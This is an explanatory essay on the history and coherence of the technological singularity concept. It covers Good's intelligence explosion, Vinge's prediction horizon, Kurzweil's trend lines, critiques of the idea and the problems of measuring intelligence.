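# The Technological Singularity: Whether the Concept Is Coherent and What It Implies for Many AI Systems

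## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which accelerating technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), breaks the continuity of human history. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, economists and philosophers have used the phrase to mean different things. Some mean that technical progress keeps speeding up. Others mean a date beyond which nobody can forecast, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, or one machine taking control of the world. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

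Three terms recur in the debate. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps build its successor, whether or not people still take part. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A unitary agent is a system that acts as one decision-maker with one set of goals, such as a chess program but not a stock market.

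### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea that history speeds up towards a limit is older than the computer. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) say in their overview of the debate, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, that the American writer Henry Adams was probably the first person to describe a technological singularity. In essays of 1904 and 1909, Adams proposed measuring progress by the coal that society burned, drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line, and calculated that the curve would reach that line by about 2025.

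The word came later, from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), that they had talked about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. This is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own statement. It is a single sentence that gives no mechanism or date and does not mention intelligent machines. It directly follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

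In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) supplied a mechanism. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby's intelligence would be mainly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton's would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning scientific progress far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

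Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) condensed this into the argument that most later accounts repeat. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Each machine could be better than the one before and still take longer to design its successor, in which case there would be improvement without an explosion.

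Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his recollection of first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and a passage from his short essay in *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impossible to see through as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. For him this was partly a problem of craft, because a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

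*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might "wake up"; people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first route requires a free-standing AI. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He allowed that the singularity might never come. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off in the early 2000s, bringing a golden age but also an end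 to progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis to trend lines. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the singularity as a "future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil put the date at around 2045. He based the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress is exponential because each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next. On this account, the rate of growth also rises, because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) sets out Kurzweil's equations, which produce a double exponential. This grows faster than any ordinary exponential but has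 a finite value at every date, so the most widely read account of the singularity does not contain a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The heads of AI companies have since adopted the vocabulary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Vinge's 1983 passage alongside two remarks from 2025. Elon Musk said in February that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June that we had already passed the event horizon. In physics, nothing inside a black hole's event horizon can escape, and no signal from inside can reach an outside observer. The metaphor can therefore mean either a point of no return or a limit on foresight, and it is easy to confuse the two.

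### Four claims under one name

Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature. They include a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the point when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Another is progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg said few people, if any, think plausible. Most of the literature falls into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI, had already described them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), giving each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

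The core claim of the accelerating change school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school.

Vinge represents the event horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and that the future will then differ in kind from anything familiar. Its strong claim is that the future after a superhuman intelligence arrives is absolutely unpredictable. The school argues that predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue, and that predicting what a superhuman intelligence will do would likewise require being at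 least as intelligent.

Yudkowsky's remaining school, to which he assigned Good and himself, expects an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

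Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster is assuming that prediction still works once superhuman minds exist, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, and that chips keep improving at the pace set by human engineers, which contradicts the strong claim about an explosion. Nobody can hold all the strong claims at once, and an argument for one is often an argument against another.

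People who predict a singularity often also claim that one system will pull far enough ahead to take control of everything else. Neither Yudkowsky's schools nor Sandberg's list of nine treats this claim separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton. Sandberg came close to the idea when he asked whether a singularity would be local, a leap by one entity or small group, or global, a change in the whole economy. In 1962, Good had expected the machines to communicate so as to act together, and thought that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. A takeover claim is about how many systems end up in control, which is a separate question from how fast they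 improve.

It takes only a few cases to pull the four claims apart.

Technological change can accelerate even if no machine comes near human ability. People with ever better tools may invent things ever faster, and forecasters may still track the change quite well.

A break in history can also come without any acceleration. In a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover, machine ability rises by the same amount every year while human ability stays constant. Observers notice little while the machines are far below them. Then the machines cross the fairly narrow range between dull and brilliant people and keep improving. Prediction may also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Sandberg describes a model of market prices by Kay Hamacher in which small errors about the present can grow exponentially, so that forecasts become worthless beyond a certain time.

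An intelligence explosion need not make the future unpredictable in every respect. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win. An explosion also need not end in a takeover, because if several groups run the feedback loop at similar speeds, or learn from one another's results, they may all surge together. A takeover could also happen without an explosion, if someone slowly built up a lead through ordinary engineering. The only firm dependence is that an explosion implies acceleration, since it is by definition a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. But the acceleration may be confined to AI research while the rest of technology moves at its usual pace.

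### A quantity, an acceleration and a break

To test any of these ideas, one has to specify what is growing. Eden and colleagues challenged scientists and philosophers to state what their singularity hypothesis claims and how anyone could refute it. They counted a text as dealing with a technological singularity if it combined discontinuity with acceleration, meaning growth in some quantity. Different authors had chosen computations per second per dollar, economic output, and the flow of energy through matter. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws on this to define a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, added superintelligence to the earlier criteria of acceleration and discontinuity, which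 would exclude Adams's claim about coal.

Some uses of the term fit this form better than others. In the version Thorstad examines, the growing quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the break comes when agents several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. Kurzweil's forecast also fits, with computation per dollar as the obvious quantity. The event-horizon claim fits badly because it describes a break but doesn't require a growing quantity. A takeover is one way the break could happen.

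"Accelerate" can refer to absolute or relative growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 grows steadily in absolute terms, since each step adds one unit, while one that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows steadily in relative terms, since each step adds 100 per cent. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow at a rate of 0.1 a year.

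| Type of growth | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the same amount every year | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential: the same percentage rate throughout | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Hyperbolic: a percentage rate that rises with the quantity | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | – | – |
| S-shaped (logistic), with a ceiling of 10 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 9.66 | 10.00 |

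For the first few years, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could hardly tell the linear, exponential and S-shaped rows apart. The hyperbolic row diverges from the others because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many such doublings fit into ten years, so the hyperbolic row reaches infinity at that point, while the exponential row stays finite at every date.

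The choice of growth curve matters a good deal for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty years. Most authors who model an explosion have therefore assumed faster growth, usually hyperbolic. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

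Hyperbolic curves have described real data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted one to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit well until about 1970, when growth began to fall below it, and the day has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the same kind of growth will return in software, where automated AI research would pack years of advances into months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sensibly argues that hyperbolic growth may be a good model until the quantity nears its ceiling, just as exponential growth often describes the start of a process well even though some limit later bends it into an S.

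### Incoherent, false or unsupported

Critics of the singularity make three complaints that are easy to run together, and each calls for a different reply.

The idea of a singularity is incoherent if the words do not add up to a definite claim, so that no possible course of events would make it true. For example, a person who says that "progress" will become infinite, but cannot say progress in what, is open to this charge. Eden and colleagues doubted that the notion was coherent because accounts of it disagree about its causes, its timing, whether it is an event or a period, and whether it concerns machines or enhanced people. But this disagreement shows only that the word is ambiguous, since several clear claims can share one name. Eden later concluded more narrowly that only some "singularities" are implausible or incoherent. Answering the charge of incoherence requires a definition rather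 than more data.

People who call the idea false accept that it makes sense but deny that a singularity will happen. The physicist Theodore Modis, who wrote "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" for the volume by Eden and colleagues, argues that technological progress always levels off after a period in which it seems to accelerate. This dispute is empirical, and a defender has to show that AI will be an exception or that progress will level off at a point too high for the limit to matter.

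Saying that the singularity hypothesis lacks evidence is a weaker claim than saying it is false, and often easier to defend. Thorstad believes the hypothesis is false, but he argues that its supporters have not given enough reason to believe it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But he points out that the hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue across many orders of magnitude, and that fast growth so far is poor evidence that it will. Good evidence from AI research would answer this objection, but not the objection that the hypothesis has no definite meaning.

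Sandberg noticed that people often confuse these complaints. They hear "singularity", think of a mathematical infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, including the many versions that involve no infinity. The 1960 population forecast shows why the complaints should be kept separate. It was coherent, because it specified a quantity, a curve and a date, and it had evidence behind it, because it fitted two millennia of records, but it was false.

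## Is the word "singularity" meaningful, or only a metaphor?

In 2023 the journal Philosophy and Technology published an argument for abandoning the concept of a technological singularity. The author argues against singularitarianism, defined as the claims that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act deliberately to make it benefit humanity, or at least do no harm. Both claims rely on the concept, so both fail if the concept does. The argument is a trilemma, in which the author presents three options open to a defender of the concept and tries to show that each is bad.

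1. Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite value. Such points turn up in theories but probably never in nature.
2. Taken as a metaphor for some enormous change that technology will bring, the prediction outruns the evidence, because the data fit a curve that levels off equally well.
3. If the word has neither a literal nor a metaphorical sense, it is nonsense, and the two claims that use it are meaningless.

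The author concludes that researchers should stop searching for the right definition and drop the concept.

### The literal sense

The author gives three examples of literal singularities. The function 1/x has no value when x is zero. The density of a black hole, its mass divided by its volume, becomes infinite at the centre, where the volume shrinks to nothing. The speed of water circling a plughole is inversely proportional to its distance from the middle, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the middle, although nothing can move faster than light. In the two physical cases, physicists conclude that the theory has left something out. The author expects that any formula in which machine intelligence becomes infinite has also left something out.

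That is right about infinity, and hardly anyone disputes it, but the drain shows why it settles so little. Suppose that water ten centimetres from the middle moves at 10 centimetres a second. The formula gives speeds of 20 centimetres a second at a distance of five centimetres and 50 at two, and these are reasonable predictions. Friction stops the speed from rising only very near the middle. The speed at two centimetres still matters to an insect floating in the basin, whatever happens at zero.

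A growth formula can likewise be a good model over a finite range and stop applying before it reaches infinity. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion reaches infinity at 18 months. If its formula held for only the first eight months, intelligence would have little more than doubled. If it held until three days before the 18-month point, intelligence would already have risen a thousandfold and changed history, so the formula's later failure would make no difference. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to explain where the formula stops applying and why it stops there. The population curve of 1960 stopped fitting when the world had fewer than four billion people, far too few to mark a break in history.

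The author anticipates part of this. In a 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that physical limits would prevent an infinity but thought that the finite rise before those limits mattered enough. The author objects that Chalmers must either take the word literally and admit that the event is impossible, or take it as a metaphor and face the second objection. Chalmers does not have to choose between these. *The Singularity*, his later reply to critics, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above human levels, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. That definition uses words in their ordinary sense and does not require an infinity. The name came from mathematics by analogy, much as "greenhouse effect" came from gardening. Climate scientists use that term to make a literal claim, even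 though the atmosphere does not keep in heat the way a glasshouse does.

### The metaphorical sense

The second option is for people who mean an event or period, before the middle of this century, in which technology radically changes civilisation and perhaps human nature. The author ascribes to them an argument that Eden and colleagues had set out: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect it to keep accelerating for several more decades; if it does, it will transform bodies, minds and societies; so a transformation is likely. The evidence comes from charts of transistors per chip, computing power per dollar and the price of memory, which all show exponential improvement.

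The author rejects the inference from past to future acceleration. An animal population grows quickly until food runs short, then levels off in an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the charts fit both shapes equally well. Philosophers would say that the data underdetermine the choice between them.

This objection concerns evidence rather than meaning, and it is a good one against anyone who relies on trend lines alone. But if both curves fit the data equally well, the data support the forecast that progress will soon level off no more than they support a singularity. The author defends that forecast by appealing to a natural law of S-shaped growth, which comes from the work of Modis. Modis has conceded weaknesses in the method, and the author responds that when later data contradict a well-fitting S-curve, the fault may lie with the forecaster, the fitting program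 or the data, and the law still stands. That response could excuse any failed fit, so it makes the law about as hard to refute as the singularity.

An S-curve doesn't rule out a transformation either, because its ceiling may be high. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 0.1 a year has almost stopped growing by year 50 if its ceiling is 10. With a ceiling of 10,000, it reaches about 146 by then, against 148 for exponential growth with no ceiling, so the ceiling would hardly matter to someone planning for the next fifty years.

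*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces Kurzweil's reply through his books. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but because every new technology builds on earlier ones, he expects a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, that adds up to exponential growth. This explains how computing could keep improving after engineers can no longer shrink transistors, but it doesn't show that a new technology will always arrive to replace the old one. A long cascade could also be the lower half of one larger S-curve.

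The author also cites reasons to expect a slowdown. Andrey Korotayev has examined three historical curves, for world population, global development and Kurzweil's list of evolutionary milestones, whose formulas reach infinity between 2026 and 2029. He interprets those dates as turning points after which change will slow. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that AI research will slow down because researchers must study each newly discovered component of intelligence separately and then work out how it interacts with the rest. Either argument may be correct, but both are reasons to think the forecast is false, and a forecast can be false only if it means something.

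The trilemma barely addresses one important position, Good's argument that machines could design better machines. The trilemma's author finds it hard to imagine an argument for the singularity as influential as the one from accelerating trends, but Good's is surely a candidate. It relies on a mechanism and needs neither a trend line nor an infinity. The author discusses it under the literal sense of "singularity", as if refuting the infinity also refuted the mechanism.

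### The charge of nonsense

For the third option, the author draws on critics who regard all talk of a singularity as baloney, and on the philosopher Karl Popper's test for science. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it could in principle be shown to be false. The author reasons that claims containing a nonsensical notion cannot pass this test and are therefore pseudoscience.

Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to separate science from everything else, not as a test of meaning. "Somewhere in the universe there is a mountain of solid gold" can't be falsified, because there are always more planets to search. Yet everyone understands the sentence, and a single discovery would prove it. "There will be a singularity some day" is the same kind of sentence, provided the speaker has said what would count as one. Adding a date, such as Kurzweil's 2045, makes it falsifiable as well.

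The author also infers that the claims are unfalsifiable from the premise that the concept is nonsense, and so cannot use their unfalsifiability to support that premise. The only independent support is a complaint that writers on the singularity define one obscure term using others, such as "superhumanity" or "artificial general intelligence". This is a fair criticism of some of them, but it has much less force against Thorstad, who states the hypothesis as a definite claim about how far and how fast self-improving AI will outstrip human intelligence, and then argues against it on the evidence. "Intelligence" may turn out to be a poor quantity to measure, but that is a specific problem with one term.

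The case for dropping the concept is weak without the third option. Even if a literal singularity is impossible and the evidence for a metaphorical one is poor, we still need the concept to explain why, just as engineers need the concept of a perpetual motion machine to explain why nobody can build one.

The author also criticizes the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2008 defined a singularity broadly, as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends followed by uneven and very rapid change. By this definition, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry both count as singularities. The author compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "glory" means a nice knockdown argument because he chooses it to mean that.

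The comparison is unfair. Humpty Dumpty uses a familiar word in a private sense and explains himself only when Alice objects, whereas Hanson states his definition, so other people can check cases against it. A century in which the economy kept growing at its old rate would not qualify, even if Hanson wanted it to. Physicists did something similar when they gave "work" a technical meaning under which a person holding a heavy box still does none. The suggestion that Hanson use plainer words is more reasonable, since readers could easily mistake evidence of a singularity in his sense for evidence of one in Vinge's.

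The best reason for using the word "singularity" less is that writers mean different things by it. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, uses it for a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable, which need not involve any acceleration. Chalmers's definition requires a rapid rise in intelligence and leaves open whether people stay in control. So two forecasters could agree on every event of the next fifty years and still disagree about whether those years included a singularity. Vinge wrote in 1998 that the label's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, and he rather liked another writer's alternative, "the transcendence".

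Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, argues that ethicists should set aside the subject as well as the word, because he thinks it is hype that distracts them from present harms such as algorithmic bias. That claim about priorities depends on how likely and how serious the various harms are, not on what "singularity" means. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but still takes the subject seriously, finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

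### Vinge's black hole

The trilemma hardly covers the version in which the singularity is a limit to prediction. The best source on that version is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), a debate among futurists and scientists. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list.

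Vinge explained in his answers that he had partly wanted to convey a "prediction horizon". General relativity, and mathematics before it, had given him the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and scientists need a more complicated one. In a black hole, that place is the centre, where Einstein's equations give an infinite density and physicists no longer trust them. Vinge expected people's models of the future to fail in the same way once minds greater than ours drive events.

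The comparison with a black hole confuses the singularity with the event horizon. The singularity is at the centre, while the horizon is some way out, where Einstein's equations still work. Astronomers outside the horizon can measure the black hole's mass and spin, so anyone who takes the analogy seriously should expect to know some broad facts about the hidden future. The analogy also fails because the inside of a black hole stays hidden from outside observers forever, whereas people who live through the arrival of superhuman AI will learn at least some of what comes next.

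### Forecasting that forecasts will fail

The strict form of the horizon claim, that nobody can know anything about what follows superhuman intelligence, is hard to state without contradicting it. Vinge wrote in 1993 of an "opaque wall across the future", but in the same essay he predicted that beyond that wall the human era would end and progress would become much faster. Bostrom, who took part in Hanson's debate, objected on practical grounds that people who really believed the claim would have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome, because they could not tell which of their actions would lead to one.

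Vinge defended a milder version, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson replied that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Vinge admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had no "killer argument" for it and had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

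Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, suggested that people might be able to make coarse predictions about superhuman minds without fully understanding them. He gave the example of a butterfly, which has no understanding of people but avoids large animals, and this helps it escape someone with a net. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that physics already rules out some possibilities. However clever an AI is, it very probably cannot send a signal faster than light.

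The mild version can be a real forecast if it is about forecasters. One commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an online introduction to the singularity, asked whether the horizon is the limit of a shrinking "predictability timescale". Researchers could measure something like this by collecting experts' predictions for one, five and ten years ahead, comparing them with a crude rule such as "the present trend continues", and finding the longest period over which the experts still do better. It would be evidence for the mild version if that period kept shrinking towards zero as AI improved, and evidence against it if the period stayed at five years. A comparison of this kind is essential because technology forecasters made many mistakes before anyone had built a capable AI, and without one, each new mistake looks like confirmation.

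### Does the horizon recede?

In the same email discussion, Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, argued that the singularity recedes as people approach it, like a horizon at sea. He saw it as the limit of each observer's vision rather than a destination. As technology amplifies people's intelligence, they can imagine more, so the limit moves outwards, and whatever level they reach seems ordinary and human to them. He thought some people alive in 1998 would already have found the internet incomprehensible. He concluded that the singularity is always in the future.

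Vinge had written the opposite five years earlier, comparing the singularity to a shock wave that "moves closer as we accelerate". Which of them is right depends on whether foresight improves as fast as technology does. Suppose that observers can foresee the consequences of at most a tenfold improvement in some technology. If the technology doubles every two years, their horizon is about six and a half years away. If it starts to double every six months, the horizon shrinks to twenty months. To see six and a half years ahead again, they would have to foresee the consequences of a ten-thousandfold improvement. Tools that make people somewhat cleverer might not be enough for that, and people without the tools would fall behind first.

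Lorrey's version also loses most of what made the idea interesting. A limit that stays ahead of everyone has no date, so Vinge's dated forecast of superhuman intelligence could not be about it. Such a limit is also compatible with every possible history, including one in which technology stagnates.

Musk's and Altman's 2025 remarks about an event horizon show the ambiguity in practice. Altman thought humanity was already past it and added that "the takeoff has started". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reads "event horizon" as a point of no return, which AI would cross when a system could keep improving itself without ongoing human intervention, given only computing resources, power and data. This reading turns Altman's remark into a definite claim, which Klainerman thinks is false. He grants that AlphaEvolve, a system that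 proposes and tests changes to algorithms, has worked on some of the algorithms used to train its own language model, but he sees no self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence in that. Newer systems could prove him wrong if they kept improving themselves without ongoing human intervention.

If the event horizon is instead a limit on foresight, the two halves of Altman's remark are in tension, because announcing a takeoff tells people what to expect. In these remarks, neither man mentions anything that would have looked different if the horizon had still been a year away. Physics provides no such sign either, because according to general relativity, a person falling into a very large black hole notices nothing unusual while crossing the horizon. Feeling that one has or hasn't crossed it is therefore no evidence.

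### Why the horizon is silent about one AI or many

If nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, nobody can know whether it will contain one AI or a million. Anyone who accepts this premise contradicts it by predicting either that a single system will take over or that many will balance one another's power. Vinge acknowledged that his core claims left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted".

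He still ranked some scenarios, and thought the most probable was a very fast takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, meaning large numbers of small linked processors. The second was no singularity at all, because engineers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification, in which machines make people smarter, tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of humanity and its technology into something like a single organism. The ranking reflected his views on software and networks in 1998, and he could not have derived any of it from the horizon metaphor.

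Bostrom's contribution to the debate suggests that how much anyone can foresee depends partly on how many AIs there are. If many independent AIs compete, economic theory should predict some of what they do. If one AI dominates, its values are the best guide to what it will do, and its makers may have chosen those values.

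## Is intelligence a single quantity that could explode?

An intelligence explosion requires something that grows, and most accounts say that it is intelligence. This assumes, first, that any two minds can be ranked, with either one more intelligent or both equal. It also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale that lets us compare the gaps between minds or call one mind ten times as intelligent as another. A ranking alone doesn't provide such a scale, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show how far apart the runners were.

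Some claims about superhuman machines need more of this structure than others. The claim that machines will surpass people requires only that intelligence can be ranked. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which requires comparing the sizes of two gaps. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or 100 to 1,000 times. Such multiples require a scale with a true zero. Weight has a true zero, but the Celsius scale doesn't, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. IQ also lacks a true zero. Psychologists set the average at 100 and work out each person's score from their standing in the population, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

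### Ranking minds

Müller (2020) complains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and intelligent agents as "well-ordered", although neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. (An explosion requires only that any two agents be comparable, which is slightly weaker than a mathematical well-ordering.) Intelligence may instead have many dimensions. If one person is better at arithmetic and another is a better judge of character, nobody can say which is more intelligent without deciding how much each skill counts.

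The same problem arises for AI. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Someone who cares mainly about software would rank Fable first.

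People also disagree about what to measure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Suppose that two systems play chess equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a benchmark of chess skill, but on Chollet's view the first is far more intelligent.

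The idea of superintelligence still has meaning despite these difficulties, because a system that is better than another at every task ranks higher under any weighting of the tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) relies on something close to this when it defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a minimum, it suggests that the system should beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Nearly any weighting would rank such a system above any person. The weights matter much more for today's systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and for any claim about how fast these systems are improving overall.

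### One capacity that feeds itself

Chalmers replied in his 2010 paper to the objection that intelligence has many dimensions. His argument requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, not general intelligence. Systems with more of this capacity must be at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. The capacity must also be linked to something else people care about, such as scientific ability, so that large enough gains in one bring gains in the other. An explosion could then happen even if the machines were very bad at other things, such as judging character.

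This answers the objection, but Chalmers still has to show that such a capacity exists and that the link holds. To support the first point, he observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so intelligence and design ability are different. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the example, because Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and the difference between Turing and an average person may not have been small. Thorstad is right about the example, but this doesn't show that no capacity amplifies itself. AI systems now help write the code for their successors, which Turing's machines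 could not do.

Several recent models of self-improvement track computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that the explosion in these models is in the supply of AI labour. He doubts that unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off on problems without such a check. AI could therefore still be worse than people at some tasks after an explosion in efficiency.

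### What the numbers mean

Thorstad's best example of a number without a clear meaning comes from computer chips. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts this figure to explain what sort of intelligence it refers to, and why more of it should proportionally increase the ability to design AI. The figure also depends on the scale. If each doubling of the transistor count adds one point, computers gained about 25 points over the same period.

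He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

The results for chess and Go are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. As Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The table shows an imaginary chess program that starts level with a human opponent and gains 50 Elo points a year. The human never improves, and for simplicity there are no draws.

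| Measure of the program's progress | Year 0 | Year 8 | Year 16 | Year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Elo points | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Odds of beating the opponent | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share of games won | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

All three rows describe the same games, but progress is linear in the first, exponential in the second and close to a standstill by the end of the third. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But this doesn't help the defenders much. The odds improve tenfold between years 16 and 24, yet the results barely change because the opponent was already losing almost every game.

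Taking the logarithm of a measure therefore turns exponential growth into linear growth. It can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth, but it can't remove an infinity. Suppose a quantity grows hyperbolically, reaching 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99, and approaches infinity at year 10. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, 2 and 3 at those times, and it too passes every finite number before year 10. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. If growth reaches infinity at a certain date on one measure, it does so at the same date on every similar measure.

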